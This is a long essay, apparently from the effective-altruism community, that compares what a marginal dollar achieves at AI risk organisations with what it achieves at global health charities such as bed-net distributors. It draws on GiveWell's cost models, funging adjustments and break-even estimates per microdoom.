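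Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 Impact Evaluation* found a similar pattern among its donors. Nearly 60% of the money they recorded went to improving human wellbeing, and slightly more than 10% went to "creating a better future", the category that covers AI risk. Slightly less than 10% went to animals, and the rest went to multiple or unknown causes.

These figures allow a rough guess at how much of the money would go to global health if donors who gave up on AI risk divided it among their other causes in the same proportions as before. In a follow-up survey of about 600 people that Elsey and Moss report, the average respondent would give 23% of the movement's resources to AI risk and 30% to global health. Global health therefore has 39% of the 77% that goes to causes other than AI risk, and would receive the same share of the redirected money. The same calculation with Giving What We Can's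 donations, leaving out the unclassified ones, gives about 86%.

Both figures are probably too high for people who give to AI risk organisations, because they describe the average member or donor. Someone who chose METR is likely to care less than average about global health and more about other threats to humanity. The figures also count people who would keep the money as donating all of it.

At 39%, the critic in the earlier invented case would narrowly fail, because each dollar the donor moved would do about 4.5 units of good instead of 5. If the other charities did 2 units per dollar instead of 1, the critic would narrowly succeed. Effective altruists choose their other charities with some care, so whether the critic succeeds could depend on how much good those charities do.

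### How firm is a pledge?

Among donors to AI risk organisations, those who have taken Giving What We Can's pledge are the most likely to give to global health charities instead, because the pledge commits them to donate to highly effective charities for life.

Most effective altruists are not in that position. Only about a fifth of those who reported their 2019 donations had given a tenth of their income, and the median respondent gave about 2%. Some pledgers also stop keeping the pledge. In reply to a reader's question, Giving What We Can's staff guessed that 40–50% of the people who had pledged before 2021 were recording a donation each year. Some of the others may give without recording it. But Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people were abandoning the pledge faster than the organisation had previously estimated, although those who stayed gave more over time.

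Some donors may also care more about AI risk than about giving in general. Elsey and Moss asked whether people would have joined the movement if it had done little about the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought they probably would have, and 32% thought they probably would not. The question was about joining, not donating, but the answers suggest that a sizeable minority might give less if they stopped believing in their cause.

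Even if every small donor to AI risk switched to bed nets, the amount moved would be modest. Giving What We Can's 20,000 or so donors record a little over $80 million a year. If AI risk and related causes still receive about a tenth of that, they get roughly $8 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Small donors matter more to an organisation such as METR, which refuses money from the AI industry.

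### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's main financial backers, and his charitable fund had been making grants for AI safety. AI risk organisations suddenly lost a large donor, so the collapse is the closest thing to an experiment in what happens when a large part of the field's money disappears.

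Some existing donors gave more than they had planned. In late 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* reported a round of $21.3 million, just above the top of its estimate. That included $9.6 million from a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. In 2024 he exceeded his pledge by $9 million, and Coefficient Giving began to expand its AI grants soon afterwards. But these donors might have given as much even if FTX had survived, because ChatGPT came out in the same month as the bankruptcy and greatly increased attention to AI.

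There is little sign that FTX's collapse turned effective altruists towards global health. The 2022 survey ran in November and December, as FTX was failing, and the next one was in 2024. Between the two, respondents raised their ratings of AI risk and animal welfare but not of any other cause. These ratings measure opinions, which can change without donations changing. Changes in donations are hard to interpret because the prices of cryptocurrencies and technology shares also fell in 2022, and many donors to both causes hold such assets.

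The collapse of FTX is poor evidence of where donors would send their money if criticism persuaded them to stop funding AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried stopped giving because he lost his fortune, so he had no money to redirect to global health. The collapse can still show whether other funders step in when an AI risk organisation loses a donor.

### New money from AI companies

The fortunes now coming from AI companies are much larger than anything FTX promised. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. That is about a hundred times what Coefficient Giving gave to all causes in 2025.

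Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic itself will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the same valuation.

Charities can spend very little of this money today. The founders have stated an intention to give, and the amount will depend on the share price. Many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe". *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Coefficient Giving that much of the money it expects from other donors depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets".

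Employees' gifts are less hypothetical. Anthropic matches donations of shares, and about half of its staff take part in donation matching. Early employees could have the company add three dollars to every dollar they gave. If a critic persuaded one of them to keep $1,000 of shares that still qualified for that rate, charities would lose $4,000. The critic could not cause this loss once the shares were in a donor-advised fund, because the company would already have matched them.

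Nobody outside Anthropic knows how its founders and staff will divide their money between AI risk and global health. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote a guest post about his own donations for GiveWell's blog in 2010, so he has long known the case for global health. Some of the money may go to other causes. At least one co-founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children, and the head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes.

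Anthropic's fund may give little to either AI risk organisations or global health charities. The company mentions AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund, and says that much of its safety research will continue in-house. Anthropic does have one project in poorer countries. Observer reports that it and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million to using Claude for work such as screening possible vaccines and supporting health workers and farmers.

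The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, less than 1% of the stake's value. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* guesses that a quarter will go to what the foundation calls AI resilience, which covers the safety of AI models but also cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. If critics persuaded the foundation to drop this work, its other priorities suggest that the money would go to medical research, workers or local communities before bed nets.

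Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. A tenth of that would be twice what all the funders in the *Bulletin* expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has already spent months preparing to grow and has arranged a larger supply of the mobile phones its recipients need. Such charities may find it easier to win over donors who have not yet chosen a cause than donors who have settled on AI risk.

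## What an extra dollar to global health charities achieves

If donors move money from AI risk to global health, the good it does there depends on what an extra dollar achieves at that time. GiveWell publishes unusually detailed estimates of what its grants achieve, and its calculation for bed nets is a good example.

### From a dollar to a life

In December 2024 GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for about 35 million nets in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Zambia. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* contains the calculation for Nigeria, which starts from a notional $1 million:

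1. Getting one child under five to sleep under a net costs $20.20, so $1 million reaches about 49,500 children.
2. About 22% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 38,500 extra children.
3. Each net gives the equivalent of 1.2 years of full protection before it wears out.
4. Without nets, malaria would kill about 0.68% of these children each year. Over 1.2 years that is roughly 315 deaths.
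5. Nets prevent about 55% of those deaths, which saves about 170 children.

That comes to a little under $5,900 per child. A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, but reaching a young child costs several times as much because some nets go unused and most people who sleep under the rest are older than five.

Saving the lives of children under five accounts for half of the benefit that GiveWell counts from the nets. Preventing deaths among older children and adults accounts for another 20%. The remaining 30% is extra income, because children who have malaria less often may earn more as adults. GiveWell puts these benefits on one scale, on which doubling a person's consumption for a year is worth one unit and averting the death of a child under five is worth 116. On that scale, the nets are about 12x GiveWell's benchmark, or about 6x if only the lives of children under five are counted.

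GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and drawbacks that it does not model in detail. It takes off 4% for risks specific to the charity and 15% because other funders might have paid for some of the nets. The result is about 15x, or $4,300 per life saved. The $4,300 figure is lower than $5,900 because it counts survivors of every age.

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) relies on a review of randomised trials in which handing out nets cut malaria cases by 45%. Mosquitoes have become more resistant to the usual insecticide since those trials. GiveWell thinks this makes nets 5% to 30% less effective, depending on the place and the type of net, because some newer nets contain a second chemical to counter resistance.

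The number of children who would die without nets is much harder to establish. Countries with a lot of malaria keep poor records of why people die, so GiveWell relies on international estimates that sometimes disagree. When GiveWell began using more than one source, its estimate of malaria deaths in Chad rose by 72%. It also counts children who died of something else after malaria had weakened them. In 2023 it assumed 0.75 such deaths for every direct malaria death, and for the 2026 Congolese grant it assumed about 0.57.

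GiveWell's staff give each input a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the true value. The last column shows how the 15x for Nigeria would change if only that input varied.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a child under five | $20.20 | $15.15 to $25.25 | 20x to 12x |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 22% | 14% to 30% | 16x to 14x |
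| Years of protection | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 10x to 19x |
| Yearly deaths from malaria without nets | 0.68% | 0.34% to 1.02% | 7x to 22x |
| Deaths that nets prevent | 55% | 44% to 66% | 12x to 18x |
| Discount for funging | 15% | 26% to 3% | 13x to 17x |

If the death rate is at the bottom of its range, the nets' estimated cost-effectiveness falls to 7x, which was below GiveWell's bar at the time. Several inputs could also be wrong in the same direction, so the overall uncertainty is greater than any one row shows. GiveWell (2017) warns that it does not take its estimates literally.

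The income gains have the weakest support. They rest on two studies of historical campaigns against malaria in the Americas and India, and GiveWell cuts the combined result by 70% because it doubts the quality of the evidence. Even after that cut, GiveWell is "nervous" about the share of the total benefit that comes from income gains. The cost per life saved does not depend on them, so a donor who cares only about saving lives can ignore them.

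### Checking the predictions

In 2023 GiveWell admitted that it had paid too little attention to whether its predictions about nets came true. It has since examined its earlier grants in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where provinces distribute nets at different times. Using a national survey from 2023 and 2024, GiveWell compared households fairly near each other on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets.

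Malaria infections and child deaths from all causes were both lower after a campaign, by about as much as GiveWell had predicted when it made the grants. Neighbouring provinces may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their clinics, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But unlike the old trials, it covers recent nets in the country where GiveWell now spends the most on them. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and is reviewing the results.

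The survey also showed that more than 80% of children under one slept under a net in the months after a campaign, but only about half did two years later. GiveWell's model predicts about 20% after three years. The Congolese grant therefore includes money for a second round of nets in up to five provinces where malaria kills the most children.

GiveWell expects that grant to avert one death for about every $4,100. Its estimates for nets have been similar for years. It put the cost per life at $4,500 for its grant in Guinea in 2020, and Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* puts the average for two malaria charities at about $5,000 in 2022–2024. So $5,000 is a reasonable round figure for a typical malaria grant, though the true cost could easily be twice that. GiveWell's best guess for the Congolese grant is 16x, with a range of 5.4x to 20.8x.

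### When other funders react

GiveWell thought there was a 20% chance that its money in Nigeria would displace another funder's, but it applied a discount of only 15% for this funging. The discount is smaller because the other funder would spend the displaced money on something else, and GiveWell estimates that the Global Fund's average programme is worth about 5x.

Without the discount, the Nigerian nets would rate about 17.6x. GiveWell's grant therefore has an 80% chance of doing 17.6x worth of good and a 20% chance of doing only 5x:

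**0.8 × 17.6 + 0.2 × 5 ≈ 15**

GiveWell put the chance of displacement at 15% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 25% in Chad and Zambia, though it thought anything from 0% to 50% was plausible for Zambia. It based these figures on past spending and on conversations with the other funders. In Chad, for instance, the Global Fund's list of requests it could not yet pay for included $22.5 million of nets, roughly what GiveWell planned to provide. GiveWell thought the Global Fund might find the money but probably would not.

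Some grants only make aid arrive sooner. The American government's malaria programme supports net campaigns in ten Nigerian states, including the four that GiveWell chose. GiveWell believed that all ten would eventually get nets without its help, but 48 to 55 months after the previous round. It expected the grant to shorten that gap to about 40 months. Replacing nets earlier helps because old nets protect few children, but it does less good than providing nets that would otherwise never arrive.

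GiveWell gave no credit in Nigeria for leverage, meaning drawing other funders' money into mosquito nets. In its 2023 estimate for Uganda, the leverage adjustment was −0.19%.

Sometimes the other funder does not pay. The December 2024 grant set aside about $10 million for 4.4 million nets in the Congolese province of Ituri, on condition that somebody else paid to deliver them. The Against Malaria Foundation thought that buying the nets would make the Global Fund more likely to pay for delivery. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended another $9.6 million to cover delivery, which brought its total for the campaign to about twice the original amount. GiveWell still rated the campaign at 16x.

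GiveWell's grants can also displace the charity's own money. When GiveWell made the December 2024 grant, the Against Malaria Foundation had about $20 million not yet assigned to any campaign. GiveWell expected that paying for the four countries in full would free that money for nets elsewhere, but it was unsure how the foundation would choose where to spend it. A small donor who gives directly to the foundation faces the same uncertainty.

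The largest risk, which is harder to quantify, is that other funders learn to expect GiveWell's money and plan around it. GiveWell's discount covers only the chance that someone else would have paid for a particular campaign. GiveWell will supply about two-thirds of the money for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. It acknowledges that becoming the dominant funder in a country could lead others to cut back, in this round of campaigns or a later one.

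### Why large funders have left gaps

In *A drowning child is hard to find*, Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, argues that small donors should distrust the figure of $5,000 per life. Roughly ten million people die each year from infections, malnutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth. At $5,000 per life, saving them all would cost $50 billion a year, and halving deaths from malaria would cost about $1.55 billion. The Gates Foundation alone could have afforded either for a while.

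Hoffman concluded that either the large foundations were hoarding money while millions of people died, or there were far fewer chances to save a life for $5,000 than donors believed. In either case, he saw no reason for small donors to fill the gap, and he advised readers to treat the published costs as "marketing copy".

He also pointed to GiveWell's 2015 recommendation that Good Ventures fund all of the most valuable gaps at GiveWell's top charities but only about half of the good opportunities overall. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) explains that if one foundation filled every gap, other donors would learn to give elsewhere. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, thought that a foundation so much richer than the other donors should pay more than 80%. Good Ventures stopped using GiveWell's formula in 2016 and now sets a budget.

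Alexander Gordon-Brown objected in a comment on Hoffman's post that the $50 billion would be needed every year, whereas a foundation can spend its endowment only once. The Gates Foundation was giving away a few billion dollars a year. It could have spent everything in two or three years, but would then have had nothing left for later opportunities. Gordon-Brown added that many of these deaths would cost far more than $5,000 each to prevent, so the total would exceed $50 billion. Hoffman replied that this supported his argument, because it meant donors could save far fewer than ten million lives at $5,000 each.

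Hoffman was right that such opportunities are limited. In 2021 GiveWell decided to hold back $110 million of the $500 million or more it expected to raise. According to Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (2021), GiveWell had lowered its bar to between 5x and 8x and still could not find enough programmes that met it.

But opportunities remained in 2026, when GiveWell believed that about half of the 92 million nets in the Congolese grant would have had no other funder. It estimated that 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have gone without a campaign, though Coefficient Giving puts the number at ten. One reason for the funding gap is that the Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo has about 11% of the world's malaria deaths and already receives less than it needs.

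Coefficient Giving, a large funder, eventually paid 77% of the grant, close to the share Hoffman had proposed. The grant also resembles a test he had called for, in which a rich foundation would pay for enough treatment in one country to make the fall in deaths unmistakable. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about as many deaths over three years as malaria now causes there in one year, and an effect of that size should be visible in later health surveys.

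Hoffman's objection lowers the value of a small donation. Donors to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund supplied $57.9 million of the Congolese grant. If they had given less, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving might have covered the difference from their flexible funds, leaving a weaker project unfunded. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* makes this point and puts the value of such a project at about 6x. A small donor who helps pay for nets rated at 16x may therefore add only 6x in value.

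### Lower bars and a billion dollars

GiveWell lowered its bar from 8x to 6x in early 2026. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) explains that GiveWell sets the bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, so the bar falls when it expects more money. GiveWell estimated that the change would lead to about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made.

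In July Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It also halved the cost-effectiveness bar for its own work on global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, where 1x is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. To meet the new bar, a health programme must gain a healthy life-year for every $100 spent, compared with about $50 under the old one. Coefficient Giving estimates that the new bar equals about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, which uses a different unit.

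An extra dollar does less good when a funder's bar is lower, because funders pay for the best projects first. When GiveWell's bar was 8x, an extra donation let it fund one more project at about 8x. GiveWell now expects to fund that project anyway, so an extra donation pays for one at about 6x, which does 25% less good. The nets have not become less effective, and most of the programmes GiveWell funds are still well above its bar.

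The Nigerian nets, at 15x, saved a life for $4,300. A programme with the same mix of benefits would save a life for about $8,100 at 8x, $10,800 at 6x and $14,300 at 4.5x. These are rough comparisons because programmes near the bar may have a quite different mix, since some mainly raise incomes or prevent anaemia.

Even at the lower bar, a donation does a great deal of good. Coefficient Giving will pay $100 for a healthy year of life, a five-hundredth of what Britain's health service would pay in 2015. Few donors could do more good with their money elsewhere in health, and most people who give to charities in rich countries could do far more good by giving at 6x instead.

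The value of an extra dollar may fall further. GiveWell's 6x is equivalent to about 1,330x in Coefficient Giving's unit, so the weakest grant GiveWell will make still does about a third more good per dollar than the weakest Coefficient Giving will make. Coefficient Giving wants the two to be equal, which GiveWell could achieve by lowering its bar again. Otherwise, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own bar or sending GiveWell more of its health budget.

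Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion a one-off surge. It expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more in future, partly because of fortunes made in AI, and wants to save lives while doing so is still relatively cheap. Charities also need time to hire staff and open new programmes before they can spend much larger sums. Another reason to give now is that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that poor countries need less health aid later.

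GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. It aims to spend at least $2.5 billion on new malaria grants from 2027 to 2032, and expects to grant more than $1 billion to other programmes in 2027.

GiveWell tries to start each year with enough money to pay for all of that year's grants. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows that the organisation raised $616 million in the year to January 2026 and directed $427 million to charities, nearly all of which it could have paid from money it held at the start of that year. A donation in December 2026 will therefore probably pay for grants in 2027 or later, and its value depends on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness bar at that time.

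### Aid cuts and new wealth

In 2025 the American government cut foreign aid, freezing payments, ending projects and laying off staff. Over the following year GiveWell approved 25 grants, worth $53 million, to fill urgent gaps left by the cuts, and more than half of that money went to malaria prevention. By July 2026, about $50 million of GiveWell's grants that year had gone to similar gaps, including in HIV treatment and family planning. According to GiveWell, some American funding for malaria was restored, but other areas suffered larger cuts.

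Cuts like these raise the value of a donation because they leave good programmes without money and make it less likely that another funder would have paid for them. GiveWell (2025) therefore told donors that their giving could do more good than before the cuts. But cuts can also make a programme more expensive for other donors. Large funders used to pay to deliver many of the nets that the Against Malaria Foundation bought, and when they stop, someone else has to pay for delivery.

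Aid cuts and new money both affect GiveWell's bar. It was still 8x in December 2025, after most of a year of cuts, when GiveWell (2025) expected needs to keep growing. It fell to 6x a few months later because GiveWell expected more money. New money therefore seems to have outweighed the aid cuts so far, at least among the programmes GiveWell has had time to investigate. There may be better opportunities in areas it has only begun to study, such as medical oxygen.

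Global health charities can still use more money. More than four million children under five die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* reports that the Against Malaria Foundation was about $200 million short for nets in 2026, and that the Malaria Consortium could use another $100–200 million a year for preventive medicine. These gaps are large for ordinary donors but much smaller than the sums that AI companies' founders and staff may give away.

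According to The Economist, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has forecast that new wealth could raise the marginal cost of saving a child's life from about $5,000 to $15,000. Part of that rise may already have happened. On the Nigerian figures, $15,000 per life is about 4.3x, just below the bar that Coefficient Giving adopted in July. The $5,000 figure is for typical malaria grants, while the cost-effectiveness of adding money to a well-funded programme is already closer to the bar.

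The forecast depends on AI fortunes that may shrink or go to other causes. If little of that money arrives, the funders who spent heavily in 2026 will have less left, and the bar could rise again. Further aid cuts would leave more gaps for donors to fill, and governments might cut more readily if they see private donors taking over.

Research could keep the cost down as well. Coefficient Giving had more to spend at the end of 2025 but lowered its bar only from about 2,100x to 2,000x, partly because it had found new projects as good as its old ones. GiveWell, with a much larger staff, is looking for similar opportunities. For nets, the cost could rise or fall. Malaria vaccines will leave fewer deaths for nets to prevent, and mosquitoes may become resistant to the newer insecticides, but nets that last longer would protect more children for the same money.

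If Berger is right, the timing of donations to health charities matters. A dollar that reaches a charity when saving a life costs $5,000 does three times as much good as one that arrives when it costs $15,000. A donor who stops giving to AI risk organisations but leaves the money in a donor-advised fund for several years may therefore do much less for global health than one who gives it to health charities immediately.

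## What an extra dollar to AI risk organisations achieves

GiveWell expects its grant for bed nets in Congo to avert one death for about every $4,100. No AI risk organisation can offer a comparable figure, because nobody has observed how much any of them lowers the chance of extinction. It is easier to calculate how much an organisation would have to lower that chance to do as much good per dollar as bed nets.

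### The break-even price

A microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of extinction, saves 8,000 present lives on average. Saving that many through global health charities, at $5,000 each, costs

**8,000 × $5,000 = $40 million**

An AI risk organisation that averts a microdoom for less than $40 million saves more present lives per dollar than a typical malaria grant. If the cost of saving a child's life rises to $15,000, as Alexander Berger has forecast, the break-even price triples to $120 million.

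Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants, $100 per healthy life-year, can be used to price a microdoom by the life-years it saves instead of the lives. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, as Bostrom assumed, and would live them in full health. A microdoom then saves 320,000 life-years, which would cost $32 million to gain through health grants. If the catastrophe were ten years away, people alive today would lose only about 30 years each, and the cost falls to $24 million.

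All these prices are based on the assumptions that the catastrophe kills everyone and that every life, or every year, counts equally. Also counting catastrophes with survivors would make AI risk work more valuable, and counting future generations would raise the break-even price enormously.

Donations to AI risk organisations match bed nets if every $40 million averts one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. A $1,000 donation would therefore have to lower the probability of extinction by one in 40 billion. That effect is too small to detect, so it is easier to judge the field as a whole. The main funders expect to spend about $1.8 billion in 2026. To match bed nets, their grants would have to avert 45 microdooms, or 0.0045 percentage points of risk. In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while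 superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The year's grants would have to remove about 1/670 of the risk the experts estimated, or 1/84 of the risk the superforecasters estimated.

A critic who discourages donations to AI risk organisations also has to account for the fact that some of the money won't go to health charities instead. If 39% of the money went to health charities and the rest achieved nothing, discouraging the donations would do harm whenever the AI organisation could avert a microdoom for less than about $103 million.

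### Estimates of the effect on extinction

In one online exchange, two people asked whether doubling everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety would save more lives than giving the same money to GiveWell's charities. They took the sum to be $500 million, so the AI money had to avert 12.5 microdooms. One of them multiplied four guesses:

- an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, arrives in our lifetimes
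- a 5% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe
- a 10% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone
- 1% of the problem solved by the spending.

The product is 40 microdooms at $12.5 million each, about three times as cost-effective as bed nets. Both thought either option could still prove better. If the money solved 0.3% of the problem instead of 1%, it would be only about as cost-effective as bed nets, and neither had any evidence for the 1%.

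One set of models, which their author called extremely naive, estimates the effect of an additional safety professional rather than an additional dollar, measured in microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of extinction) averted over a career. In the simplest model, the field grows from 350 people to 10,000 and lowers the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, so each newcomer averts about ten microdooms. A second model assumes that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce and reaches 20 percentage points at some ideal size. The next person to join then averts 49 microdooms, because a logarithmic curve is steepest while the field is small. A third assumes that the existing 350 people have already achieved a ten-point reduction, and that a tenth of them did 90% of it. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31.

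Suppose that employing such a person costs $300,000 a year for ten years. Averting ten microdooms would then cost $3 million, or $300,000 each, which is more than 100 times as cost-effective as bed nets. This advantage depends entirely on the ten-point reduction, which is an assumption. If 10,000 people lowered the risk by only 0.07 points more than 350 people do, each microdoom averted would cost about $40 million and the advantage would disappear.

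The field has also grown, to about 1,100 people by one count from 2025. If returns are logarithmic, the gain from one more person is inversely proportional to the field's size, so tripling the field cuts that gain to a third. The average of 286 is also a poor guide to the next donation because the few people who achieve the most will probably find funding first, leaving the next dollar to pay for someone closer to the median.

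In 2026 a first-year university student built a calculator for the same question and chose cautious inputs to find a lower limit. The student put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and assumed that each doubling of all safety research to date removes 5% of the risk. In the calculator, a new graduate would have about three and a half years to work before AGI arrived, and would add the equivalent of 1.7 years of average research to a total of roughly 15,000 years. Only 30% of that would be work nobody else would have done. On these inputs, the career was equivalent to $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities.

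That figure counts 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the eight billion alive today, it falls to about $1.2 million. Employing the graduate for those years at $300,000 a year would cost about $1.1 million, so on these inputs safety research does roughly as much good per dollar as bed nets.

The 0.75% figure was a mistake. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, which would make the research roughly 33 times as valuable. The 5% per doubling has an even weaker basis, since it came from a comment under an earlier forum post, and the student acknowledged that nobody had measured it.

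The student also cut the estimated value of GiveWell's charities by about a quarter, mainly because AGI might soon eliminate diseases such as malaria. This reduction makes sense for a donation that would arrive after AGI, but a net that keeps a child alive in 2028 is just as useful if malaria disappears in 2033.

For people alive today, estimates based on published inputs range from about as good as bed nets to hundreds of times better. The work can be worthwhile even if the danger is small. But every estimate depends on how much safety work reduces the danger, and every figure for that is a guess.

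### Counting research instead of lives

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that avoid this guess by measuring only the research produced. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies them to training programmes and measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by an average research scientist on making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. Work counts for more if the topic is more relevant or the researcher is more able.

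The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, an average of 1.16 research years per student. Without the programme, their research would have no relevance to safety. The programme therefore adds 11.6 years of safety-relevant research, or 58 per $1 million. The full model adjusts this for ability, topic, the chance of leaving the field and how soon the research happens.

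| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |

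In the model, one scientist produces 84 research years in a single year because the modellers assumed the scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant. They also assumed that the scientist would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety, which is generous, since such a person might well have found another safety job.

Timing matters even more. The modellers valued research 20% less for each year of delay because early work shapes a young field. Together with adjustments for changes in productivity and for people leaving AI research, this cut the estimate for the stipends from 18,000 research years per $1 million to 340. At that discount, one research year today is worth about as much as six done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because later researchers had more advanced AI to study, a research year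 today would be worth less than a quarter of one done eight years from now.

A charity can count its spending and its participants, and find out what jobs the participants took. The modellers drew on surveys of people who run such programmes, but they described most of their assumptions as "first-pass guesses" and had not discussed the Atlas figures with its main organisers. A companion model for professionals shows how much the results can depend on such guesses. Its estimate for a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference was 29,000 research years per $1 million, because the modellers assumed that many guests, including professors who each counted as ten scientists, would shift their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards.

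These models can help a donor choose between AI safety programmes. Stipends look about 70 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, a gap large enough to remain even if some of the guesses behind it are wrong. But the models cannot show that either programme is more cost-effective than bed nets. The break-even price of a microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk, is $40 million. That would fund 13,600 research years through stipends if the programme could grow that much at the same cost, but the donor would still need to know whether that much research would reduce the risk by one in a million. The models' unit also covers only research, so it leaves out the work of lobbyists and politicians.

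In 2025 Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, tried a broader comparison. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes about 20 hours spent trying to estimate the cost-effectiveness of marginal donations, which produced a classification of organisations but no estimates. Some organisations try to ensure that developers release AI only when it is safe, through testing or regulation, while others try to make the AI itself safer. The report identifies 13 nonprofits doing the second kind of work with superintelligence in mind. Six of them were publicly seeking donations, and the report expresses uncertainty about how to rank even those six.

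The effect of an extra dollar is hard to estimate partly because results take years to appear, while the field changes much faster than global health does. GiveWell can rely on trials that took years to run. The field is also small, so anyone who publishes a harsh assessment may soon have to work with the people it criticises. Large funders make private estimates but gain little from publishing them.

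In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a single model to divide donations between causes. The model compares funds such as GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Frontier AI Fund of Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors. It scores AI grants by the years of life they are likely to save by preventing catastrophes, and lowers each fund's score as that fund receives more money.

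Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes two of its assumptions as uncertain: how much a project can reduce extinction risk, and how that risk is split between AI, disease and nuclear war. Small changes to the split can shift a significant part of the money. One reader worried that the team's strong background in animal welfare and catastrophic risks might bias its many judgement calls. A team member replied that the project's leader had begun in global health research, and that publishing the inputs lets critics point to any they think are wrong. This openness is an advantage over a funder's private estimate, but it doesn't make the assumptions better supported.

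### Who would have paid anyway

What a donation achieves also depends on whether the work would have happened without it. To help judge this for malaria charities, GiveWell can study how other malaria funders have behaved in the past. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving provides more than half the money, so much depends on what it would do if a small donor didn't give.

Take an invented project that averts a microdoom for every $20 million. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a large funder would have paid for it, and that this funder will otherwise spend the money on work that averts a microdoom for every $80 million. A donor who gives $1 million then averts

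**0.4 × 1/20 + 0.6 × 1/80 = 0.0275 microdooms**

That is one for about $36 million, slightly below the break-even price. A project that looks twice as good as bed nets is only slightly better once the donor allows for other funders giving less in response.

Small donors can avoid this by supporting projects that the large funders have turned down, but those projects may be worse. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* questions whether a refusal is such strong evidence against a project. Coefficient Giving funded the research group Timaeus several months after Manifund gave it a start-up grant, so an early lack of interest from a large funder did not mean that the project was poor. The head of the Center for AI Policy said he did not know what criteria Coefficient Giving had used to reject his group. That makes it hard for others to tell whether the rejection was a bad sign.

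Coefficient Giving turns down some projects for reasons that have little to do with their quality. Its staff are short of time, and Good Ventures, which provides most of its money, has stopped funding some kinds of work, including many right-leaning think tanks and groups connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This estimate gives small donors a good reason to follow those recommendations, but donors who choose rejected projects on their own can't assume the same advantage.

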